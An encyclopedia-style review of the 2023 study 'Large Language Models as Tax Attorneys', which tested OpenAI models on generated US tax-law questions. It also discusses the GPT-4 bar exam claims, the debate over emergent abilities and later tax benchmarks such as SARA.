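# "Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys": the 2023 study of OpenAI models on US tax law

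## Tax law, language models and the Stanford group in early 2023

*Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023), by Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, studies how accurately four OpenAI language models answer questions about United States tax law. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions. The authors gave each model computer-generated multiple-choice questions, sometimes with the relevant statutes or regulations and sometimes without. Accuracy rose with each newer model, but GPT-4, the newest, still fell short of the near-perfect answers the authors would expect from a professional tax lawyer.

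The nine authors posted the paper as a preprint on 12 June 2023 and published a revised version, Nay, Karamardian and colleagues (2024), in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on 15 April 2024. The revision is slightly more cautious. Where the preprint stated that the models' progress "will have profound implications for the practice of law", they changed "will" to "could" and limited the claim to "areas similar to tax law".

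The journal issue was about complexity science and law, an approach that treats a legal system as a network of many parts that adapts without central control. In *A complexity science approach to law and governance*, the issue's editors, Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024), took the tax paper as strong support for the view that models can already "understand" and apply the law, or will soon be able to. Choi's CV (2026) lists the tax paper as invited.

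### The authors and CodeX

John Nay, the lead author, was a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. Stanford Law School and the university's computer science department founded it jointly in 2005. Its main subject is computational law, which CodeX defines as the branch of legal informatics "concerned with the mechanization of legal reasoning". Lawyers, programmers and entrepreneurs work there together, and research and business overlap closely. Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which makes AI for legal and compliance work. The company later joined CodeX as a corporate affiliate, according to Law360's *Norm Ai Teams Up With Stanford University's CodeX*.

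According to Stanford Law School's page *John Nay*, Nay led a project at CodeX on using legal informatics to align AI with human aims. His proposal that AI systems should learn society's wishes from law ("Law Informs Code") recurs throughout the tax paper. He and his co-authors wanted to measure the legal ability of language models to help govern AI, make legal services cheaper and better, and find inconsistencies in the law.

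Two of the co-authors were law professors. Sarah Lawsky, a tax scholar then at Northwestern, wrote the lecture notes that the team gave the models in one version of the test. Jonathan Choi, then at the University of Southern California, had already led a study called "ChatGPT Goes to Law School". The rest of the team came from Stanford, the University of Michigan (engineering), the University of Washington (computer science) and SimPPL in India, except for one independent researcher in Northern Ireland. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, paid for the work of one author, Meghana Bhat, and for some of the computing.

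### Statutes, regulations and basis

Congress writes the federal tax statutes, which make up Title 26 of the US Code, also called the Internal Revenue Code. The Treasury Department fills in the details in the Treasury Regulations, which are published in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). The regulations cover, for instance, whether a foreign company may choose to be taxed as a partnership. To answer a question, a tax lawyer finds the provision that governs the facts, checks that its conditions are met, and calculates the amount.

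Many of these amounts depend on basis, the figure a taxpayer subtracts from the sale price to find the taxable gain or loss. Basis is often what the owner paid. In one of the paper's questions, Zahra owns property worth $41,000, with a basis of $33,000. If she sold it for $41,000, her gain would be $8,000. Instead, she dies and leaves the property to Dylan, who sells it several years later for $37,000.

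An heir's basis is the property's market value at the date of death, so Dylan has a loss of $4,000 ($37,000 − $41,000). Using Zahra's basis instead gives a gain of $4,000, which was also among the answer options. That answer would generally have been correct if Zahra had given Dylan the property while she was alive, because he would have kept her basis. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, but anyone who applies the wrong rule will still get the wrong answer.

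### Prompts, retrieval and worked examples

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. The model answers by continuing that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so any instructions, examples or documents in the prompt can change the answer.

Retrieval means finding legal text that may bear on a question and placing it in the prompt. In 2023, the whole tax code was too long to paste into a prompt. The version of GPT-4 that Nay and colleagues tested accepted 8,192 tokens, and their extracts from the US Code averaged about 250 tokens each, so it could take about thirty extracts and nothing else.

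Few-shot prompting means showing the model a few solved examples before the real question. The tax study used three. The examples show the kind of question and what an answer should look like.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The model's intermediate results then become part of the text it continues from. In Dylan's case, the model would write down his basis before subtracting anything.

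These techniques mattered more then than they do now, because newer models largely reason step by step without being prompted to. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found that rephrasing the prompt did not change the best models' accuracy. But switching off the built-in "thinking" phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points.

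### The bar exam result

The tax paper appeared three months after the most famous legal test of a language model, which used the Uniform Bar Exam. Many US states use this two-day exam to license lawyers. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essay questions and two longer practical tasks. Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz had earlier tried GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). The model trailed human test-takers by about 17 percent, and Bommarito and Katz guessed that a model might pass within 18 months.

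OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A day later, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues first circulated their results from *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). All four authors had ties to CodeX or the legal technology company Casetext, and one had ties to both. They estimated GPT-4's score at about 297 out of 400, above the pass marks of 260 to 273 set by the states. It answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2 percent for a version of ChatGPT and 68 percent for the average student. The paper and the tax study were later published in the same journal issue, which Katz co-edited.

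GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam caught the public's attention. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave its score as 298, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, and placed GPT-3.5 around the 10th. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated the 90th-percentile figure that April, along with the phrase "a watershed moment" from the announcement by CodeX and Casetext. Pablo Arredondo, a co-author of the bar exam paper, had co-founded Casetext, which was selling a GPT-4 product to law firms. He called GPT-4 the first model "smart enough" to power professional-grade legal tools but insisted, with good reason, that it needed a lawyer's oversight. In early 2023, as the Baker Institute's *AI and Taxes* recounts, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the court imposed sanctions.

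On 18 May 2023, before the tax preprint appeared, Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, a critique of the claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile. OpenAI had not documented how it arrived at that figure. Martínez found that the most likely source was a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, which most people take after failing in July. Compared with July test-takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile.

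The published version, Martínez (2024), goes on to compare GPT-4 with people sitting the exam for the first time. No official distribution of their scores exists, so he assumed a normal one. Its mean, μ, is 287.6, twice the first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half. For the standard deviation he used

σ = (x − μ) / z,

where x is the pass mark in New York and z is the standard normal value that matches the share of candidates who failed there. On that curve GPT-4 lands at about the 62nd percentile. Roughly 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, so among those who pass, the share that GPT-4 beats is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45 percent. (That agrees with the paper's table; its abstract says 48.) On the essays and practical tasks alone, GPT-4 beat only about 15 percent of those who passed.

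Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part and got 75.6 percent, almost the same as the original figure. He had more doubts about the written half. Two of the original authors had marked it without the official rubric or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew whose answers they were reading. The original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The pass still looks fairly safe, because GPT-4's written score of 140 would have to drop by 27 points, nearly a fifth, before the total fell below 270.

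Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions, so all three got at least 88 percent right. Descrybe sells a rival product, so it had no motive to overstate their scores. There is also better evidence now on written answers. Professors at the University of Maryland's law school graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students and gave it marks from A+ to B, according to the ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better a year later.

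### The worry about memorised questions

Developers gather training text for language models largely from the internet, where past exam questions are available, often with their answers. A model that scores well on a published exam may therefore be recognising questions from its training rather than reasoning about them. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, says that one has to assume this happened with the bar exam.

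Katz and colleagues had foreseen the objection, so they had OpenAI check each of their questions against GPT-4's training data. OpenAI reported that the questions were not in it. This is evidence, but it comes from the company whose model was being tested, and outsiders could not repeat the check. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) makes the same complaint.

Nay and colleagues instead wrote a program that fills in each question's names, facts and numbers at random, so that no model could have seen the finished question before. The training text may still have included the statute and textbook explanations of it. But tax lawyers are expected to know the statute, and the purpose of the randomization was to rule out remembered answers.

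### Why tax law

A program can write legal questions by the hundred only if it can also work out the right answer to each. Many legal questions have no single right answer, but many tax questions do. Once the facts are fixed, Dylan's loss is $4,000, so checking a model's answer is mechanical. This was one of the authors' four reasons for choosing tax, and probably the one that shaped the study most. However, a test made of questions with definite answers leaves out the ones on which lawyers disagree, and the authors concede that clear-cut questions are only a small part of a lawyer's work.

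They also liked that tax authority is concentrated in two sources, the Internal Revenue Code and the Treasury Regulations. In fields that judges have developed case by case, the relevant law is scattered across many decisions. For tax, the team could treat the two sources as complete and search only those. That holds for the questions they chose but not for tax practice in general. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes US tax law as hundreds of thousands of pages, including court decisions.

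Tax questions usually require logic and often arithmetic, so a model must do more than find and repeat the right passage. Tax also matters to nearly everyone. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme cite an Internal Revenue Service estimate that the average American spends $270 and 13 hours on filing. They think a language model alone is poorly suited to the job because mistakes can bring costly penalties.

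## The 2023 experiment and its results

### A program that writes tax questions

Nay and colleagues randomised their questions with Python code that starts from a standard situation, such as an heir selling inherited property. With each question, the code also produces the answer options, the correct choice, an explanation and a citation to the provision that determines the answer. The team later used these citations to give the models the exact provision needed for each question.

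The generator probably grew out of a website that Lawsky built for tax students. In *Teaching Algorithms and Algorithms for Teaching*, Lawsky (2021) explains that the site generates random problems with objectively correct answers, and wrong options that reflect common student mistakes. Her description of the site, quoted in beSpacific's *Lawsky Practice Problems*, mentions "randomly (but thoughtfully) generated numbers". Nay and colleagues cite the site but do not state the connection. They posted the study's data on GitHub, but anyone who wants the generator's code has to ask Lawsky.

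OpenAI's own publicity for GPT-4 shows why it was worth testing models on new questions. *BLT* (2023), a study of how models handle basic legal text, recounts that when OpenAI introduced GPT-4, its president, Greg Brockman, gave the model several sections of the tax code and had it calculate the taxes of an imaginary Alice and Bob. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) recognised the facts, which matched a case in their own data set down to a percent sign at the start of the line. The data set had been public since 2020, so GPT-4 could have seen the case in training.

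No model could have been trained on the study's finished questions, but it could have been trained on similar ones. Lawsky's site was already public, and a 2022 MetaFilter post, *different types of problems toggle...different facts and relationships*, reproduced three of its problems with answers. The post was probably too late to matter, since OpenAI has said that most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, but the site itself is older. This seems a fairly small concern, because someone who knows the usual form of a question still has to apply the rule to new facts.

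### Seven types of question

The code generated 100 questions of each of seven types. Three types make up the CFR exam, whose answers come from the Treasury Regulations:

- **Check the box:** whether a business may choose how it is taxed, and what its status is with or without that choice.
- **Restricted property, employee:** the tax result for an employee who receives property as pay but must give it back under certain conditions.
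- **Part gift, part sale:** the seller's gain, or the recipient's basis, when an owner sells property for less than its value as a partial gift.

The other four make up the US Code exam:

- **Restricted property, employer:** how much the employer may deduct for the same kind of pay.
- **Unrestricted property:** an employee's gain on selling property that she received as pay with no strings attached.
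- **Basis:** the treatment of property that someone receives as a gift or inherits, or that an owner sells cheaply to a tax-exempt organisation.
- **Qualified business income:** the size of a deduction that section 199A gives to owners of certain businesses.

(The paper's appendix describes the employee questions as asking what the employee may deduct. That is probably a slip, since an employee who receives property as pay normally has income to report.)

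The choice of topics is narrow. Three of the seven types concern property as pay, and none covers topics such as depreciation or mortgage interest, which Lawsky's site also covered. Even so, similar facts can call for different rules. Suppose someone owns property worth $100, with a basis of $40, and sells it for $50. If the buyer is a friend, the seller subtracts the whole basis and has a gain of $10. If the buyer is a charity and the seller can deduct the donated part, she can subtract only half the basis, because she received only half the value, and her gain is $30.

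### Aurora's shares

The paper prints GPT-4's answers to two questions, one of which concerns an employer's deduction. Grasshopper, Inc. hires Aurora in September 2023 and sells her company stock for $15 a share when it trades at $18. She must return the stock if she does not stay four years. This restriction expires in 2027, when each share is worth $23, and she sells in 2028 at $25. How much per share may Grasshopper deduct in 2027?

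Under Section 83 of the Internal Revenue Code, Aurora has no income from the stock before 2027 because she could lose it until then, unless she elects otherwise. Her income in 2027 is the stock's value at that point minus what she paid, so $23 − $15 = $8. Her employer may deduct "an amount equal to the amount included" in her income (U.S. Code, 1994), which is also $8.

The question has ten options, and it is easy to see how a student might arrive at most of the wrong ones:

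| Option | A way to reach it |
|---|---|
| $0 | Assume Aurora elected to pay tax in 2023, which leaves nothing to deduct in 2027 |
| $2 | $25 − $23, her gain after the restriction expired |
| $3 | $18 − $15, her discount on the first day |
| $7 | $25 − $18, the rise in price between hiring and sale |
| **$8** | **$23 − $15, the correct answer** |
| $10 | $25 − $15, her whole profit |
| $15, $18, $23 or $25 | Take a price from the question and subtract nothing |

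The $3 option is wrong but plausible, because Aurora did get a $3 discount. If she had elected to pay tax on it at once, Grasshopper could have deducted $3 in 2023, but one short sentence in the question states that she made no elections. GPT-4 cited subsections 83(a) and 83(h), did the subtraction and correctly chose $8.

GPT-4 also correctly found Dylan's $4,000 loss on the inherited property. The wrong options in that question are weaker, except for the $4,000 gain. The $3,000 loss may reflect the yearly limit on deducting capital losses from other income. But −$488 matches no obvious mistake, so it could be ruled out by subtraction, without knowing any tax law.

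### Scores from guessing

The number of answer options varies by question. Aurora's has ten, Dylan's has seven, and the check-the-box examples in the paper have three or four, so random guessing would score 10 percent on questions like Aurora's and 25 to 33 percent on the check-the-box examples.

This affects how much a given score is worth. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest. Its expected score is

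s = k + (1 − k) / n.

A model that scores 50 percent knows roughly 44 percent of the answers if each question has ten options, but only 25 percent if each has three, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. This estimate is crude, since a model can often rule out some options, but it shows why the same score may not mean the same thing on both exams.

### What the models could read

The team put each question to the models in five settings, which differed in the material that came with it.

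In the simplest setting, the prompt contained the question and its answer options but no legal text, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The similarity search setting added law that a computer had looked up. The team first split the statutes and regulations into subsections. A program called GTR-large then turned each subsection into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same with the question. To compare a question *q* with a subsection *d*, the system calculated their cosine similarity:

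cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The score is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. The system placed the four highest-scoring subsections in the prompt. GTR-large's training text included biomedical and scientific writing but no legal writing, which may have hurt retrieval when a question and the law used different words. For example, Dylan's question is about someone who "dies and leaves the property" to him, while the tax code refers to property acquired from a decedent.

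In the gold truth setting, the team skipped the search and used the question's citation to supply the correct source. This imitates a perfect search, so if a model still gets the answer wrong, it probably misapplied the law.

Another setting gave the models Lawsky's lecture notes on the relevant type of question. In the few-shot setting, the models saw three solved questions of the same type but no legal text or notes.

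The solved questions were not among those in the exam, but they could still reveal how to answer them. One of the check-the-box examples concerns a corporation organised in Rhode Island, and its answer states that such a company cannot choose its tax status. A model asked about a corporation from another state can copy that reasoning. This is a useful skill, and lawyers do much the same with precedents, but better scores in this setting do not show that a model knew the law beforehand or could work it out from the statute.

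### Four models and 28,700 answers

OpenAI had released all four models over about three years. A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once.

| Model | OpenAI's generation | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | 2,049 |
| text-davinci-002 | early GPT-3.5 | 4,097 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | later GPT-3.5 | 4,097 |
| gpt-4 | GPT-4 | 8,192 |

The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Each model answered with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In a final run, called "mega_run", GPT-4 received the gold truth text, three solved examples and the step-by-step instruction.

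Nay and colleagues give a total of 28,700 answers without showing how it arises. The following reconstruction fits exactly:

4 models × 5 settings × 2 (with and without step-by-step reasoning) + 1 final run = 41 runs

41 runs × 700 questions = 28,700 answers

If this is right, GPT-4 never received the solved examples and the gold truth text together without also being told to reason. The final run therefore shows how well GPT-4 did with all three, but not how much each one contributed.

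The older models' small context windows put them at a disadvantage. When the legal material was too long, the team cut it to fit, which could remove the sentence that decided the question. Four average subsections of the US Code come to about 1,000 tokens, so even davinci had room for a typical set of search results. Longer provisions, and perhaps the lecture notes, would have been more of a problem. GPT-4 may have made better use of legal text partly because it received the full text.

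### GPT-4 as the grader

The models did not always state their choice in a form a simple program could read, and there were too many answers to mark by hand. So the team had GPT-4 compare each answer with the correct option.

GPT-4 marked the answers from all four models, including its own. The task left little room for favouritism, because GPT-4 was given the right answer and only had to judge whether the other answer matched. The authors first checked its marking on a sample from all four models and found it nearly perfect, with errors in less than 1 percent of cases even among davinci's most confusing answers. Davinci sometimes named several conflicting options, and GPT-4 occasionally gave it credit for the correct one. Because davinci was the weakest model, such errors would make the progress between models look slightly smaller than it was. The authors also reviewed much of the marking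 of davinci's answers by hand and concluded that the errors did not affect the overall trends.

Davinci's low scores may partly reflect its muddled answers, since a model that cannot stick to one option will lose marks whether or not it knows the rule.

The prompt for the final run, the only prompt the paper reproduces in full, instructed GPT-4 to say "I don't know the answer" when it did not know. But the team counted only correct choices, so admitting ignorance presumably scored the same as a wrong answer, even though the difference matters a lot for a tax adviser.

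### What the team found

The paper gives its accuracy percentages only in charts. *Generative AI as Tax Attorneys*, Strąk's 2024 study of Polish tax law, reports that correct answers exceeded 90 percent on the CFR questions and 70 percent on the US Code questions. Strąk does not say which setting produced these figures, but they are most likely GPT-4's best results. They would fit the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 did very well but fell short of a tax lawyer.

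The choice of model made the most consistent difference. Averaged over the other conditions, each newer model scored higher than the one before it on both exams. The researchers take this as evidence that legal understanding may be an emergent ability.

"Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys" answers "weakly yes" to the question of whether more legal text, and more relevant text, raised accuracy for most models. Accuracy generally rose a little from no text to "gold truth", where the model received the right provision, though not for every model. GPT-4 benefited more clearly.

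Solved examples gave GPT-4 a strong boost but helped the weaker models less consistently. Similarly, step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help the older models, and the authors suggest that a model may need a certain level of ability before it benefits from extra reasoning. They report a gain for GPT-4 when the prompt contained either no legal text or exactly the right text, but do not claim one when it contained the lecture notes or text found by similarity search. One possible explanation is that careful reasoning helps little when it starts from the wrong subsection.

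The final run, which combined everything, did best on both exams. The authors call it "far better than any other setup in the experiments".

### How certain the differences are

With a limited number of questions, some differences in score will be due to chance. The standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. At 50 percent accuracy this comes to 2.9 percentage points for the 300 CFR questions and 2.5 points for the 400 US Code questions. A 95 percent margin is about twice as wide, so between 5 and 6 points either way. The slight gains from adding legal text could therefore partly be noise, at least for a single model on a single exam. Comparing settings on the same questions would reduce the noise somewhat. The rise from model to model is harder to explain away, because it appears on both exams.

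The calculation also makes the test look broader than it was, because it covers only chance variation in the names and numbers the code drew. A model that misunderstands how restricted stock works will probably miss most of the 100 questions on it, whatever the numbers are. As a sample of tax law, the exams are closer to seven topics than to 700 separate problems. The charts average over these topics, and both GPT-4 answers in the paper are correct, so a reader cannot tell where the model failed. A score of 75 percent on the US Code exam could mean that it made occasional mistakes on all four question types, or that it answered three types correctly and failed the fourth completely.

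### The cost of a poor search

GPT-4 did clearly better with the gold truth text than with the four subsections from the similarity search. The authors conclude that their search often failed to find the relevant provision. This is plausible, but even when the search found the right subsection, it also returned three others, which may have distracted the model. The authors themselves suspect that accuracy may fall as prompts get longer. Every question came with its citation, so they could have separated the two causes by counting how often the right provision was among the four, but they report no such count.

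The gap matters because, outside an experiment, nobody gives the model the correct law in advance. Finding the subsection that applies is a good part of a lawyer's job. The gold truth scores and those of the final run therefore show what GPT-4 could do after someone else had finished the legal research. To narrow the gap, "Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys" proposes trying different embeddings, varying the length and number of the extracts, and asking the model what is unclear in a question before letting it search again.

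### The missing lawyers

Nay and colleagues expect a tax lawyer to score nearly perfectly, but this is their own judgement, as no lawyers or students took the exams. They are probably right about a specialist with the statute open and enough time. A general practitioner working from memory might do much worse, especially on the section 199A deduction. The study can rank the four models, but without human scores it does not show how far GPT-4 was from the performance of tax lawyers.

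## The claim that legal ability emerges, and later tests of it

### Two meanings of "emergence"

Nay and colleagues use "emergence" in two senses. One is the steady improvement from each OpenAI release to the next. The other is a stronger claim that some abilities appear "in a nonlinear fashion" once a model reaches a certain size, and that legal understanding could be one of them. For example, hypothetical scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent from four successive models would show steady improvement, while scores of 25, 25, 25 and 90 percent would suggest a threshold.

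The bolder sense of "emergent" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Models score about as well as random guessing up to some size and much better beyond it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' results.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Wei and colleagues report a similar pattern on a test of 57 subjects, including law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially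 better.

Wei and colleagues also call a prompting technique emergent if it is useless or harmful until the model is large enough. One of their examples is step-by-step reasoning, which is important for the tax study.

### The objection about scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. The question about Aurora's shares shows how this could happen. To find her employer's deduction, a model must:

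1. see that the restriction postpones the tax
2. notice that she made no election
3. pick the 2027 share value
4. subtract what she paid
5. give the employer the same amount as a deduction

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it gets all *L* steps right with probability

accuracy ≈ p^L.

With five steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all five are right |
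|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The model improves at the individual steps at a fairly even pace, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect, because a model with a 1 percent chance of answering each question correctly would score zero on more than a third of 100-question exams and appear to have no ability.

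Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes are not independent, but their formula matched the general pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, the jumps disappeared. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that over 92 percent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods: exact match with the right answer, and multiple choice, which the tax study used.

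Multiple choice can create a jump in scores even when a question doesn't require several steps. If a model gives the right option a probability of 24 percent and the most probable wrong option 26 percent, it gets no credit. If the two figures swap, it gets full credit, although the model has hardly changed. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, would barely move. Nay and colleagues graded written answers, which do not contain these probabilities, so nobody could rescore their experiment this way from the answers alone.

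### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Berti and colleagues reject the idea that the jumps are only a product of scoring. They point out that partial credit can be misleading too: if the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. One wrong digit can make a tax bill just as inaccurate. They also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who still found jumps using the Brier score.

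Their survey also includes contrary evidence. Sun and Wang (2025) examined two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey also describes, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained models of the same size many times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between, and the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A chart with one model per size may therefore show a jump or a smooth line, depending on the random starting points.

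Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much the same within individual training runs. They studied ten runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, but earlier on average in larger models. Each time, the model had just learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model from shortly before the jump, that version recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence that some jumps are real, although the tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, were much simpler than tax law.

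Reviews from late 2026 still differ in emphasis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is disputed whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, treats sharp changes in individual abilities as a serious obstacle to predicting what larger models will do.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think both camps rely on the wrong evidence. In their view, no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to find a new mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues largely adopt this view. Nay and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so by this standard their study could not have settled the question, whatever the scores.

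### What four models can show

The tax study is weak evidence for a threshold, even by Wei and colleagues' less demanding definition. To find a threshold, researchers need to compare models that differ in size and little else. The four OpenAI models also differed in training. Davinci only continued text, while OpenAI had trained the later models to follow instructions. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's size, so the charts show progress by release date.

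The results fit steady improvement better than a threshold, since every new model scored higher than the last. If there were a threshold, the weaker models would score at about the level of guessing. Nay and colleagues do not compare the models' scores with that level, which varied with the number of answer options.

The best evidence for a threshold is that step-by-step reasoning reliably helped only GPT-4. This would count as emergence under Wei and colleagues' wider definition. But only one model lies beyond the supposed threshold, and it may differ from the others for reasons besides size. Wei and colleagues list step-by-step prompting without examples as already effective, on other tasks, in a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as davinci. Davinci may have known too little tax law to benefit, or its training may have left it poor at following the instruction.

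Later authors have interpreted the study in different ways. The journal issue's editors, Vivo and colleagues, saw "strong support" for the view that models can apply the law or soon will. In their 2025 paper on tax abuse, Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite the study as "reporting mixed results".

"Mixed" seems the better description of the 2023 data, because most kinds of added help reliably improved only GPT-4's results. However, the editors were also making a forecast, and models have since taken many other tax tests. Those tests use different questions from the 2023 exams, so their scores cannot be added to the study's charts, but they do show whether the forecast was reasonable.

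### SARA, from GPT-3 to GPT-5

The test with the longest record is the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University published in 2020. It contains nine sections of the tax code, which they shortened and edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 handwritten cases about hypothetical taxpayers. In 276 cases, the model must judge whether a statement about the law is true or false. In the other 100, it must calculate the tax owed in dollars. The researchers also translated the sections and cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a computer running the Prolog version solves every case.

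In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested a late GPT-3 model on 100 of the true/false cases, where always giving the same answer would score 50. The model got 71 right with its best prompt, which included the relevant section of the statute, and only 38 with the statute removed. Asking it to think step by step raised the score in some settings and lowered it in others. That fits what Nay and colleagues saw in their older models.

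The researchers left out the dollar cases because GPT-3 calculated poorly with large numbers. They also wrote short statutes using invented words, which the model could not have seen before. One defined a "parkinse" as any "portle" or "frestes". GPT-3 regularly failed simple questions about such rules, so gaps in its knowledge of tax law were only part of the problem.

GPT-4's first public tax calculation was also wrong, although OpenAI did not notice. In Brockman's launch demonstration, which took its case and statutes from SARA, GPT-4 calculated that Alice and Bob owed $10,597.68 for 2018. This matched SARA's answer of $10,598, but both were wrong because SARA's version of section 1 leaves out the lower tax rates that applied from 2018.

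Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) restored the missing subsection and reran the case in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* GPT-4 then gave the correct figure, $6,216.72. Its earlier answer was wrong because its prompt contained the wrong rules, which it had applied properly. A tax adviser who relied on a poor search could make the same mistake.

The same researchers then gave GPT-4 all 376 cases, along with the full set of edited statutes. It got 186 of the 276 true/false cases right, or 67 percent. A comparison with GPT-3's 71 out of 100 favors GPT-3, because that score is the best of ten setups and the prompt contained only the most relevant section, while GPT-4 had to find the rule in about 16 pages.

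Of the 100 tax bills, GPT-4 got 31 right to within a dollar and 76 to within 10 percent. It declined to answer two and was further off on the other 22. The researchers checked its reasoning in each of those 22 cases and found that it had misread statutes but made no arithmetic errors. In ten cases, for instance, GPT-4 denied taxpayers a personal exemption in years when the law still allowed one.

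Jurayj and colleagues tested newer models on the 100 tax bills, and counted an answer as correct only if it was exact to the nearest dollar. With the statutes in the prompt and no other help, GPT-4.1 got 48 right, OpenAI's o3 got 56 and GPT-5 got 76. GPT-4 had got 31 right under nearly the same conditions about two years earlier, but the newer models may have been trained on SARA and its answers.

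They also had models translate the statutes and the facts into a Prolog program, which a computer ran. If the program failed, the system gave no answer. With this method, o3's number of correct answers rose to 75, while GPT-5's fell to 53. In a third setup, the researchers supplied their own translation of the statutes and five similar solved cases, so the model only had to translate the new facts. GPT-4.1 then got 87 right and GPT-5 got 86. This third setup requires experts to translate the law first, which would be a huge job for the whole tax code.

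Some of the models came in pairs built on the same base model, one trained for ordinary chat and the other for long reasoning. The table shows how many of the 100 cases each got right.

| Base model | Parameters | Chat, direct answer | Reasoning, direct answer | Chat, own program | Reasoning, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 13 | 38 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 9 | 43 | 1 | 2 |
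| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 22 | 74 | 11 | 38 |

When the models answered directly, reasoning training roughly tripled the smallest model's score and raised the other two models' scores even more, without any change in size. In the 2023 study, such an effect could easily have looked like an effect of scale.

The results from models that write programs look more like emergence. Jurayj and colleagues note "a dramatic jump in performance with scale", since the smaller models solved almost nothing by writing programs. But Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a single faulty line can make a whole program fail. The rise could also have been gradual, since no model tested had between 70 and 671 billion parameters.

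Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost. They charged each system the full amount of any overpayment, 20 percent of any substantial underpayment, and the average filing cost of $270 whenever it declined to answer. GPT-5 with the expert translation cost $15.78 per case, far below the average filing cost. But o3 cost about $6,432 per case when it answered directly, compared with $533 for GPT-4.1. It got more cases right than GPT-4.1, but its mistakes were much more expensive.

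### German exams and American households

In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from real exams at a German university. Their benchmark, SteuerEx, has 115 questions worth 1,035.5 points in total. Models write free-form answers. Another language model then compares each answer with the content experts expect and gives partial credit.

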